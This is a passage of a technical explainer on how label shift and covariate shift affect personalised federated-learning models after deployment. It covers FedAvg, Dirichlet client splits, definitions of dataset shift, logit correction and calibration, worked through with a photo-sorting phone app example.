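# Label shift and covariate shift after deployment in personalised federated learning

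## Federated training, personalised models and the usual accuracy test

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay where they were produced. Many clients (phones, hospitals, companies) each train on their own data and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model. In personalised federated learning, each client also gets its own model, fitted to its own data. Once that model is in use, the new data may differ from its training data. The classes may occur in different proportions (label shift), or the inputs may look different (covariate shift). How much either shift harms a personalised model depends on how it was trained and how different the other clients were.

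The example here is a phone app that sorts its owner's animal photos into ten albums, one per animal. Few owners have enough photos to train a good image classifier alone, and many would rather not upload all their photos.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term federated learning and proposed the algorithm on which most later work builds, federated averaging or FedAvg. Suppose phone k holds nₖ labelled photos, out of n photos on all phones together. A loss function scores each prediction, with a low score when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Write Fₖ(w) for the average loss, on phone k's photos, of a model with parameters w. FedAvg looks for the single w that minimises

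f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Fₖ(w).

This weighted sum equals the average loss over all the photos, as if they lay in one pile. A phone with 2,000 photos therefore counts ten times as much as a phone with 200. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the phones and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen phone divides its photos into small batches. For each batch it moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.
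3. The phone goes through all its photos in this way, usually several times over.
4. It sends its new parameters to the server and keeps the photos.
5. The server averages the parameters it receives, weighting each phone by its number of photos. The average is the global model for the next round.

Phones make repeated passes in step 3 because uploading is slow compared with computing. McMahan and colleagues used these passes to cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with a scheme that takes one step per round.

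Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets this second condition because it restarts every phone from the same global model in each round.

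If the photos were assigned to phones at random, each Fₖ would on average equal f, and all the phones would move their copies of the model in roughly the same direction. But real owners photograph different things. A dog owner's phone moves its copy towards telling dogs from the occasional cat, a birdwatcher's phone moves its copy in another direction, and the server's average is a compromise that may suit neither of them.

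### Feature extractor, head, logits and softmax

An image classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns a photo into a list of numbers called the feature vector. *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning* (Jiang and Lin, 2022) uses a small network, trained on ten classes of images, whose feature vector has 64 entries. The head is the last layer and holds one set of weights for each class. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, by multiplying the entries of the feature vector by that class's weights, summing the results and usually adding a constant for the class.

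The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. If zⱼ is the logit for class j, then

p(j) = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

If the only classes are dog, cat and bird, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to the cat logit multiplies the odds of cat against dog by about 2.7, whatever the photo shows. A head can therefore favour a class through its offset alone, and a head trained on one owner's photos generally favours that owner's usual animals.

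### Giving each client its own parameters

The personalised objective looks almost the same as the global one. Each client now has its own parameters wₖ, and training minimises

Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Fₖ(wₖ)

over all the wₖ together. Requiring all of them to be equal brings back the ordinary federated problem, as Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, point out. Without any requirement the sum falls apart into separate problems, and each phone trains alone on its few hundred photos. Every personalisation method therefore adds something that ties the phones together, and the methods differ mainly in what that is.

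Fine-tuning links the phones' models by starting each one from the global model. Each phone then trains its copy a little longer on its own photos, adjusting either all the parameters or only the head. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, called this the dominant approach and warned that it tends to overfit, because it minimises the loss on the photos already on the phone, while the goal is a low loss on future photos.

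Other methods share the extractor and keep the head personal. In FedRep (Collins and colleagues), a phone first freezes the extractor and trains its head for many steps. It then freezes the head, updates the extractor, and sends back only the extractor. FedRoD puts two heads on the shared extractor, one trained with a loss that balances the classes and one trained on the owner's photos without that balancing, and adds their logits. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, observe that this sum does not change the relative contributions of the two heads when the test data change.

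*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives each phone a complete second model vₖ and uses a penalty to keep it close to the global model w*. The phone minimises Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2)·‖vₖ − w*‖², where the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. At λ = 0 the phone trains alone, and as λ grows its model approaches the global one.

APFL, which Deng and colleagues proposed as an alternative to fine-tuning, mixes a local model with the global model in proportions αₖ and 1 − αₖ, and each phone adjusts its own αₖ during training. (This α is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter α below.) According to their analysis, a phone with few photos should rely more on the global model, and a phone whose photos differ a lot from the average should rely more on the local model.

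kNN-Per needs no extra training at all. Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Federated Learning through Local Memorization*, have each phone run its photos through the global model's extractor and store the feature vectors with their labels. For a new photo the phone finds the most similar stored vectors, takes a vote among their labels in which closer ones count for more, and mixes the vote with the global model's probabilities. The phone chooses the mixing weight by checking it against photos it has held back. Marfoq and colleagues also note that when a client's data change, it is enough to add new entries to the store. That is a real advantage over retraining, though the new entries need labels, and a photo app in daily use may get very few of those.

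### Making unlike clients with a Dirichlet distribution

To study this, researchers need many clients whose data differ by a known amount, and most create them by dividing up a public data set. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided up CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They made 100 clients with 500 training images each, and drew each client's class mix (the proportion of each class in its data) from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of proportions that add up to 1. A single parameter, α, sets how uneven these proportions tend to be. As α approaches zero, each client holds only one class, and as α approaches infinity, all the clients get the same mix.

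The practice is still standard. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the same parameter α, as is common. With ten classes, each animal's share of a phone's photos averages 10% and has a standard deviation of √(0.09 / (10α + 1)). That is about 21 percentage points at α = 0.1, 9 at α = 1 and 3 at α = 10. The class mixes below are invented but typical, and the last two columns are averages over all possible draws.

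| α | Example of one phone's class mix (%), commonest animal first | Chance that two photos drawn from the mix show the same animal | Animals missing from a phone with 500 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70, 21, 7, 2, and six below 0.5 | 55% | about 5 of 10 |
| 1 | 29, 19, 14, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 18% | about 0.2 of 10 |
| 10 | 15, 13, 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 | 11% | practically none |

So at 0.1 a phone typically lacks half the animals altogether, while at 1 it usually has at least a few photos of each.

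Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by a list of average class proportions, which add up to 1, so with ten equally common classes their α = 1 matches 0.1 in the table. Another common variant draws, for each class, the share of its images that goes to each client, which also leaves the clients with different amounts of data. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) uses a measure that avoids the problem. For each client, it adds up the absolute differences between the client's class mix and the whole population's, then averages over clients, giving a number between 0 and 2. Measured against an even mix, the three example phones score 1.42, 0.66 and 0.22.

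A Dirichlet split makes clients differ only in their class mix. Every phone's dog photos are drawn from the same pool, whereas real owners have different dogs, cameras and lighting. Lin and colleagues give the example of remote sensing, where clients use different sensors and cover different regions, so both the look of the images and the class mix vary.

### The usual test

Researchers normally test personalised models in-distribution, using held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the client's own training data. Jiang and Lin, for example, divide CIFAR-10 among 20 clients and randomly split each client's images into training, validation and test sets. They test each personalised model on its own client's test images and report the average accuracy over clients.

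*Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmarks for personalised federated learning, uses that arrangement for small federations of organisations. For federations of phones, it holds back whole clients from training, since a phone that uses the model may never have helped to train it. Each held-back phone then personalises the model on half of its data and measures accuracy on the other half. In both arrangements, the test photos come from the same collection as the photos used to personalise the model.

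That has a consequence for what the score can show. If pₖ(j) is the share of animal j on phone k, and aₖ(j) is the model's accuracy on photos of that animal, the expected score is

accuracy on phone k = Σⱼ pₖ(j) · aₖ(j).

An animal that the owner never photographs has a weight of zero. The phone in the table's first row has 70% dogs and 21% cats, so a model that gets 95% of dogs and cats right and every other animal wrong would score about 86%. A program that always answers "dog" would score 70%, while the same strategy would score 15% on the α = 10 phone. High scores in very uneven federations therefore come partly from an easier task. Lin and colleagues report that when they made the clients less alike, the accuracy of three recent methods rose on local data and fell on a class-balanced test.

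In-distribution accuracy is the right measure if the owner keeps photographing the same animals in the same proportions with the same camera. In that case, it doesn't matter that the model can't recognise hedgehogs. If the photos change, the score may no longer reflect how well the model works for the owner.

### Differences between clients and change at one client

That assumption is separate from the differences among clients, though the two are easy to confuse. One phone may hold mostly photos of dogs and another mostly photos of birds. These differences exist during training, personalisation is meant to address them, and methods that handle them well score higher on the usual test. Change over time happens on a single phone. If the dog owner takes a job at a stable or scratches the camera lens, new photos will no longer resemble those used to personalise the model.

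Differences between clients and changes in a client's data over time can occur independently. Two phones with very different photos may each keep collecting the same sort of photo for years, and the data on two phones with identical class mixes may change in the same week. A method can therefore handle differences between clients very well and still fail when one client's data change.

The standard set-ups almost inevitably leave out changes in the data over time. McMahan and colleagues gave each client a fixed data set, and listed data sets that change over time among the practical issues they were setting aside. A random split then puts old and new examples in both the training and the test set, so the test score doesn't reflect any drift between them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their phone-style experiments, they sorted examples by date only for a collection of posts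 from the programming site Stack Overflow, because the other data sets had no dates.

Researchers who lack dated data often use differences between clients as a substitute for change over time. They test the dog owner's model on photos from other phones, which is called an out-of-client test. The Dirichlet parameter α then controls both how specialised the model becomes in training and how far the test data differ from the training data. At α = 10, the other phones hold nearly the same mix of animals, so the test data differ little. At α = 0.1, most of the photos may show animals that rarely appear on the dog owner's phone.

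## Definitions of label shift, covariate shift and natural shift

A job at a stable and a scratched lens both change the dog owner's photos, but in different ways. Write x for a photo and y for the animal it shows. The joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each combination of photo and animal, factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x).

In the first product, p(y) is the class mix and p(x|y) describes how photos of each animal look. In the second, p(x) describes how common each photo is, and p(y|x) is the probability of each animal given the photo, which a classifier estimates.

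Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. They sort shifts by which factor changes. With p for the distribution in training and q for the distribution in use, the usual definitions are:

- Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y). Other names are prior probability shift and target shift.
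- Covariate shift, in the strict sense: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x).
- Concept shift: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), while q(x) = p(x).

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles, where what counts as local news depends on where the newspaper is. In the photo app, concept shift would occur if an owner started filing foxes under "dog". No model can infer such a change from the photos alone. *Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) leaves concept shift out of its federated system because detecting it typically requires labelled data or expert knowledge.

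Each definition names one factor that changes and one that stays, and leaves open what happens to the other two.

### A changed class mix also changes p(y|x)

Label shift changes p(y|x), the probability that a given photo shows a dog, even though dogs still look like dogs and what it means to be a dog has not changed. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) consider and reject the idea that p(y|x) stays the same under label shift.

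To illustrate the difference, suppose a phone holds only photos of dogs and cats, and its model can detect only whether a photo shows floppy ears, pointed ears or no ears. Of the dog photos, 60% show floppy ears, 30% pointed ears and 10% none. Of the cat photos, 60% show pointed ears and 40% none. These percentages are p(x|y), which stays fixed. The owner trains the model on 800 dog photos and 200 cat photos, then adopts several cats and takes 200 dog photos and 800 cat photos.

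| What the photo shows | Dogs, training | Cats, training | Share of dogs, training | Dogs, later | Cats, later | Share of dogs, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 480 | 0 | 100% | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| Pointed ears | 240 | 120 | 67% | 60 | 480 | 11% |
| No ears | 80 | 80 | 50% | 20 | 320 | 6% |
| All photos | 800 | 200 | 80% | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The two "share of dogs" columns give p(y|x). The better guess for a photo with pointed ears changes from "dog" in training to "cat" later, although neither animal's appearance has changed. So label shift is generally not covariate shift in the strict sense.

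The floppy-eared photos are an exception, because only dogs have floppy ears here. If every kind of photo belonged to a single animal, p(y|x) would always be 0% or 100%, and a change in the class mix would satisfy both definitions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes this overlap for cases where the input fully determines the label. González and colleagues remove the overlap by defining covariate shift to also require a change in p(x|y).

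Real photos may not fit this exception, even though most of them show one animal unmistakably, because two photos that no person would confuse can have similar feature vectors. Where the vectors of two animals overlap, the right guess depends on the class mix.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that if p(x|y) stays fixed, a fixed model's predictions for each class keep the same distribution. The model therefore recognises the same fraction of dogs as before, and the same fraction of cats. In the accuracy formula Σⱼ pₖ(j) · aₖ(j), pure label shift changes the weights pₖ(j) but not the per-animal accuracies aₖ(j). Total accuracy can still fall a long way if the weight moves to animals that the model recognises badly, though correcting the class scores can recover some of the loss.

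### Two incompatible uses of "covariate shift"

Federated learning papers differ on what stays fixed when the appearance of the inputs changes. In *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning*, Bao, Wei and colleagues (2023) hold p(y|x) fixed and let p(x) change. They call this feature shift and simulate it by corrupting images. Bhope and colleagues call the same change covariate shift, and give the example of a classifier trained on clear-weather images and then used in fog or rain. In *Fed-ADE*, Park, Joe and colleagues (2026) instead define covariate shift as a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays roughly constant.

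Park and colleagues' version has several other names. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey that applies these categories to differences between clients, calls it concept drift. One of its examples is that snow covers parked cars in winter in only some parts of the United States. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) uses "feature concept skew", and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists "conditional shift" separately from covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it concept shift in problems where the label causes the input. They were trying to end this kind of confusion. Among the definitions of covariate shift they collected, one paper gave two that were not equivalent, and another, co-written by a member of their team, gave one in which p(y|x) changes.

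The two federated definitions can hold at once. González and colleagues experiment with favourable and unfavourable reviews of books and electronics. If the share of electronics reviews grows while the share of favourable reviews stays the same, p(x|y) changes but p(y) doesn't. If the same wording still expresses the same opinion, p(y|x) also stays fixed.

Image corruption can fit Park and colleagues' definition but not the strict one. Suppose a smeared lens on the phone with 800 dog photos and 200 cat photos hides the ears in half of the photos that would have shown them. The class mix is still 80% dogs, but the photos without visible ears now include 440 dogs and 140 cats, so the share of dogs in that group rises from 50% to 76%. The share changes because photos that the model could once tell apart keep their labels but move into a group where it can't.

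The strict reading is reasonable. If the smear is visible or fog fills the frame, the photo may resemble nothing in the training set, so there is no earlier p(y|x) for it to contradict. A person would still say "dog", which is the stability that Bhope and colleagues have in mind. This is a fair approximation for mild corruptions, but it doesn't help the model much because the model had no such photos from which to learn p(y|x). González and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Dirk Tasche that has the same implication. It shows that a method that estimates class frequencies by averaging a model's probabilities withstands covariate shift only if the new inputs stay within the range that training covered.

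Park and colleagues' reading fits corruption experiments better. The researcher edits the images and keeps their labels, so the class mix stays the same but p(y|x) may change. This reading also matches common usage in work on personalised models. Jiang and Lin, for instance, use "co-variate shift" for both corrupted images and newly collected ones, and keep each client's class mix in both tests. In the accuracy formula, such a shift changes the per-animal accuracies aₖ(j) and leaves the weights pₖ(j) the same, while label shift does the reverse.

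### When labels cause inputs, and when inputs cause labels

A phone in use normally gets photos without labels, so it can detect a change in p(x) but cannot directly observe the cause. In the table, the later photos consist of 120 with floppy ears, 540 with pointed ears and 340 with none. If the change is a label shift, those totals are possible only if 20% of the photos show dogs. If it is a covariate shift in the strict sense, the percentage of dogs within each kind of photo is the same as in training, so the totals imply 120 + 360 + 170 = 650 dogs, or 65%. *A unified view of label shift estimation* notes more generally that several assumptions may fit the same observations but require different actions. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arise.

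Much of the dataset-shift literature chooses between covariate shift and label shift by asking whether the features x cause the label y or y causes x. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where x causes y, as in credit card fraud, where a customer's behaviour determines whether the label is "fraud". They allow label shift only where y causes x, as in medical diagnosis, where the disease determines the symptoms.

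The reasoning rests on a principle that *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls the independence of cause and mechanism. Under this principle, how often a cause occurs carries no information about how it produces its effect. For example, more flu in a town doesn't change how flu makes a person cough. So when y causes x, p(y) can change while p(x|y) stays fixed, and when x causes y, p(x) can change while p(y|x) stays fixed. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2011) had already argued that knowing the causal direction helps with problems such as covariate shift.

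Classifying photos of animals seems to belong with diagnosis. Lipton and colleagues group the two together because objects cause sensory observations, as a dog in front of the camera causes the photo of it. On this view, label shift is the natural first assumption when the owner's animals change.

But the causal direction depends on both the image and the source of the label. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have come out differently if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If a skin lesion's label comes from a biopsy, the answer is no, so the disease causes the image. If a doctor looks at the image and calls the lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", the answer is yes, so the image causes the label. In the photo app, an owner who files photos of her own cat already knows which animal it was, while a stranger who tags them can go only by what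 they show. Castro and colleagues admit that some cases have no clear answer, such as visual diagnoses by an expert who nearly always agrees with the biopsy.

Building a corruption benchmark comes close to running this test. Someone edits the image and the label stays the same, so the label can't be an effect of the corrupted image. This is another reason to describe corruption as a change in p(x|y).

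Textbook examples don't always follow the causal rule. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls covariate shift the natural assumption when x causes y, but illustrates it with a classifier that learns from photos of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoonist decides to draw a cat before drawing it, so the label comes first, and the look of each class changes between the photos and the cartoons.

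### Natural shift

"Natural shift" describes where the new data come from, not which factor changes. Researchers collect new real examples, perhaps from another source or at a later time, instead of artificially corrupting the old ones. Any of the factors may differ, and often several do.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke University, and those in a data set from the company iCAD were older. Malignant cases made up 36 of 78 cases in the Duke test set (46%), 27 of 103 at Emory (26%) and 447 of 449 in the iCAD data (over 99%). Every model in the study lost performance between institutions. Because both the patients and the prevalence differed, the drop alone can't show how much each contributed.

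Pure label shift and pure covariate shift are idealisations. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that neither assumption is enough for common tasks. The paper studies a broader assumption, factorizable joint shift, which covers a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

Experiments on personalised models combine shifts in two ways that are easy to confuse. In Bao and colleagues' "hybrid shift", clients have uneven class mixes and corrupted images, so a single photo can be both corrupted and from a class that is unusual for the client. Jiang and Lin's mixed test draws each photo at random from one of four tests: unchanged, corrupted, newly collected, or taken from other clients.

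Jiang and Lin's test of natural shift alone is narrower than its name suggests. They distribute the newly collected images so that each client keeps its class mix from training, which removes the label shift that a new source might otherwise bring.

### Four harder cases

Winter illness is the standard example of label shift. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. Suppose that 5% is the true rate and that pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both seasons. The prior odds of pneumonia have then risen about 53-fold, so an X-ray that indicated a 10% chance of pneumonia in August indicates about an 85% chance in January. The label shift assumption fails if the winter outbreak comes from a mutated virus with different symptoms, because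 p(x|y) then changes too. González and colleagues consider a problem essentially unlearnable if all four factors change.

A new camera by itself changes how every animal looks but not the class mix. González and colleagues class a damaged sensor or altered lighting as "global pure covariate shift", in which p(y) and p(y|x) stay fixed while p(x) and p(x|y) change. As in the smeared lens example, p(y|x) may stay only roughly fixed. *Modular Federated Learning* uses a pair of surveillance cameras to illustrate both a change in p(x|y) and a change in p(y|x), which suggests the two are hard to separate in practice. A better zoom might also lead the owner to photograph more birds, which would add a label shift. The change can be sudden, as with a new phone, or slow, as when a lens wears. Bhope and colleagues distinguish gradual "drift" from abrupt "shift", while Park and colleagues model the transition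 as a mixture of the original distribution and a later one, with weights that change over time.

When a phone's owner moves to a region with different animals, the class mix changes first. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* illustrates such regional differences with kangaroos, which live only in Australia or in zoos. A simulated move can be pure label shift, because an out-of-client test with a Dirichlet split changes only the class mix. A real move also brings new landscapes, light and breeds. It may bring animals absent from the phone's training data, and then Lipton and colleagues' method no longer applies, because it requires every class in the new data to occur in the training data.

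In the last case, the mix of subtypes within a class changes. An owner whose poodle dies gets a husky and takes as many dog photos as before. The class mix stays the same, but p(x|y) for dogs changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) represents this sub-population shift as a change of mixture weights, from Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) to Σᵢ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). Each group keeps its own distribution pᵢ, and only its share of the data changes. González and colleagues give an example from ecology, where researchers combine many plankton species into a few broad classes, and a class often grows because a single species within it has multiplied. They point out that this would be an ordinary label shift if each species had its own label. Similarly, the change from poodle to husky is a label shift if the app has an album for each breed, but a change in p(x|y) for dogs if all dogs share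 an album.

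## How changed class frequencies mislead a personalised model

The best guess for an unclear photo depends partly on how common each animal is. A personalised model learns those frequencies from its owner's photos and keeps using the old frequencies after the real ones have changed.

### The class mix inside each score

Bayes' rule gives the probability that photo x shows animal y on a phone with class mix p(y):

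p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σⱼ p(x|j) · p(j).

The numerator multiplies how likely such a photo is if the animal is y by the share of the phone's photos that show y. The denominator is the same for every animal and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Classifiers normally train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss brings the output close to p(y|x). Bao and colleagues call a model calibrated if its output equals p(y|x) exactly. (The more common definition is weaker, and requires only that, for example, 70% of the photos with a 70% score for "cat" do show cats.) The logits of a model that is calibrated in the stronger sense have the form

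zⱼ = log p(x|j) + log p(j) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every animal and cancels out in the softmax. The first term depends on the photo. The second is the logarithm of the client's class mix, and it enters the scores whatever the photo shows. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, start from the same decomposition to explain why ordinary training on uneven data gives biased results on an even test set. *CalFAT* (2022) applies Bayes' rule to each federated client separately, since each has its own p(y).

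Suppose 90% of the photos on a phone show cats and 10% show dogs, and a new photo is four times as likely under "dog" as under "cat". Multiplying each class's frequency by its relative likelihood gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for cat and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for dog, so a calibrated model gives cat a probability of 0.9/1.3, or 69%. If the owner's photos are now half cats and half dogs, the products are 0.5 and 2, and the right answer is dog, with a probability of 80%.

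The 69% was correct for the old mix. Suppose 20% of dog photos and 5% of cat photos are unclear in this way, perhaps because they show only an animal's back in a dark room. Among 1,000 photos with the old mix, 45 cats and 20 dogs are unclear, so guessing "cat" gets 20 wrong, while guessing "dog" would get 45 wrong. Among 1,000 photos with the new mix, 25 cats and 100 dogs are unclear, and the model gets 100 wrong because it still guesses "cat".

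Suppose cats were nine times as common as dogs in the old mix, and the two are equally common in the new one. The model predicts "dog" only when a photo is more than nine times as likely under "dog" as under "cat", but it should now do so whenever the photo is more likely under "dog". The change affects only photos between these two thresholds, so the harm depends on how many there are. The range widens as the old mix becomes more uneven. On a phone with 70% dogs and 0.1% hedgehogs, a photo must be more than 700 times as likely under "hedgehog" as under "dog" before the model predicts "hedgehog".

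### How much of the personal advantage comes from the class mix

*On Bridging Generic and Personalized Federated Learning for Image Classification* (Chen and Chao, 2021), which introduced FedRoD, reports an experiment that comes close to isolating this term. One version of FedRoD includes a small network that takes a client's class mix as input and outputs the weights of a personal head. Chen and Chao trained this version on 50 clients with CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on 50 new clients using only their class mixes. Accuracy averaged 75.7%, against 62.4% for a version that used the global model unchanged. Fine-tuning that second version on the new clients' labelled images raised its accuracy to 80.2%, so the class mix, which is ten numbers per client, gave about three quarters of the benefit of fine-tuning.

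In the same experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the class mix added only 0.7 points, to reach 40.7%, while fine-tuning the second version added 18 points. The small network may not have learned, from 50 clients, how to turn 100 proportions into a good head. Whatever the reason, the CIFAR-10 figure can't be assumed to hold for other data. That figure also comes from a Dirichlet split, which gives a personalised model little to adapt to besides the class mix.

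### The exact correction

If p(x|y) stays fixed while the class mix changes from p(y) to q(y), the new probabilities are proportional to p(x|y) · q(y). The old ones were proportional to p(x|y) · p(y), so multiplying them by q(y)/p(y) and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the right answer. For the logits this means

new zⱼ = zⱼ + log( q(j) / p(j) ).

This is Bao and colleagues' Proposition 3.1, which they state as a change to the last layer's offsets. The idea is older, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, refer readers to a 2002 paper by Marco Saerens and colleagues for the derivation.

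In the example, the cat score starts ahead by log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81. The correction adds log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 to the cat score and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the dog score. The dog score is then ahead by 1.39, which is log 4, so the softmax gives dog a probability of 80%.

The correction uses one number per class and requires neither retraining nor knowledge of p(x|y). It does require the new class mix, which a phone must usually estimate from unlabelled photos, and it has no finite value for an animal with p(y) = 0. Even a perfect correction may not restore the old accuracy. In the example, it cuts errors on unclear photos from 100 to 25 per 1,000, but the old mix produced only 20 because unclear photos are harder to classify when the mix is even.

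### When the scores are not calibrated

Real networks are often overconfident. Suppose every gap between a model's scores is twice as large as it should be. The correction still changes the answer for the unclear photo to "dog", but with 64% probability instead of 80%. A photo that is twice as likely under "dog" as under "cat" keeps the wrong label, because the inflated gap is larger than the correction. Doubling the correction would fix the label.

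Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) therefore multiply the correction by an adjustable factor τ in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. They trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and measured the average of the per-class error rates, which is equivalent to assuming that all classes are equally common in the new data. The error was 27.2% without correction, 22.6% with the exact correction (τ = 1) and 19.1% with the best τ. On two larger data sets, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist, the best τ improved on the exact correction by less than 0.2 points, so how far the exact correction falls short varies a lot between data sets.

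The p(y) in the formula is another source of error, because the class proportions a network has learned may differ from those in its training data, which are the natural choice for p(y). Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, measure the learned proportions by averaging the model's probabilities over its training images. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, these proportions were skewed further towards the most common classes than the label counts were. On CIFAR-10 with a 200-fold imbalance, correcting with the label counts raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 77.0% to 78.3%, and correcting with the learned proportions raised it to 79.4%.

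Alexandari and colleagues also estimate p(y) by averaging the model's predictions on held-out data, but they calibrate the model first. Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method, divides all logits by a single number. They found that it left systematic errors in how often the model predicted each class, and that adding an adjustable offset for each class largely removed them. Fitting these offsets requires labelled photos that the model did not train on, so a phone with five dog photos has almost no data for fitting the dog offset.

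Federated training may make calibration harder. *FedCal* (2024) proves that on some training problems the global model's calibration error stays above a lower bound, even if the clients' class mixes differ only by a limited amount. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how large the error is on typical data. Jiang and Lin add that a personal head can easily overfit its client's uneven class mix and become overconfident.

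### When p(x|y) changes too

The correction assumes that only the class mix has changed. Suppose the owner's new dogs are of another breed, and only 2.5% of their photos are unclear in the way described, instead of 20%. Dog photos are now half as likely as cat photos to be unclear in this way. With an even mix of the two, an unclear photo therefore has a 67% chance of showing a cat, but the correction still gives an 80% chance of a dog.

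*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) repeats the derivation without the assumption and finds an additional term in each class's score, which class counts don't provide. The paper also notes that generalising from a rare class's few examples is hard. So even if hedgehogs look the same as before, a model trained on only three hedgehog photos may estimate p(x|y) poorly, and raising the hedgehog score will not improve that estimate.

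Differences between clients raise the same problem. In a Dirichlet split, a correction can in principle adapt a model from one client's class mix to another's, but between real owners it accounts for only part of the difference. Chen and Chao similarly argue that during training, clients can compensate for uneven class mixes without seeing each other's data, but differences in p(x|y) are much harder to compensate for.

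Bao and colleagues used the correction to fit a global model to new clients, estimating each client's class mix from its unlabelled images. When clients differed in class mix, average accuracy rose from 73.0% to 80.7%. When clients had corrupted images instead, which violates the assumption, it fell from 69.4% to 65.2%. If the true class mix were known and hadn't changed, the correction would be zero and wouldn't affect accuracy. Accuracy probably fell because corruption altered the model's predictions, which made the estimated class frequencies change when the true ones had not.

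### What fine-tuning changes besides the offsets

In the formula for a calibrated model, the class mix is a separate term that a change in offsets can remove, but training may not store it that way. Menon and colleagues compared two common optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates. They found that more common classes ended up with larger weights in the head under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but not under Adam. Because weights multiply the feature vector, their effect differs from photo to photo, and a fixed offset can't cancel it exactly.

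Fine-tuning may also alter the feature extractor. Jiang and Lin cite a theoretical result that, in linear models, fine-tuning all the parameters changes the extractor only for the kinds of input found in the training data, which can distort the features of other inputs. The distortion is worse when the head starts far from its best value, which is an argument for training the head first.

Experiments with deep networks are more encouraging. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers on roughly half of the classes they had been trained on, an extreme change of class mix. In one case, accuracy on the omitted classes fell from about 23% to about 3%. To test whether the features were at fault, the researchers ignored the classification head and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. By this measure,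 the fine-tuned networks classified images from the omitted classes more accurately than before. The head's scores for those classes had become too low compared with the others, and adding the same constant to each omitted class's score recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Mai and colleagues tested on images from the same domain as the fine-tuning images, whereas the theoretical result concerns inputs unlike the training data. The two findings are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that offsets can correct a change in class mix better than a change in both class mix and appearance. Mai and colleagues' good result was robust with stochastic gradient descent, but performance degraded noticeably with Adam and badly chosen settings.

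### Class-balanced training losses

Instead of correcting the scores afterwards, a client can keep its class mix out of them during training. Ren and colleagues' balanced softmax does this by computing the training probability of class j as

nⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ nᵢ exp(zᵢ),

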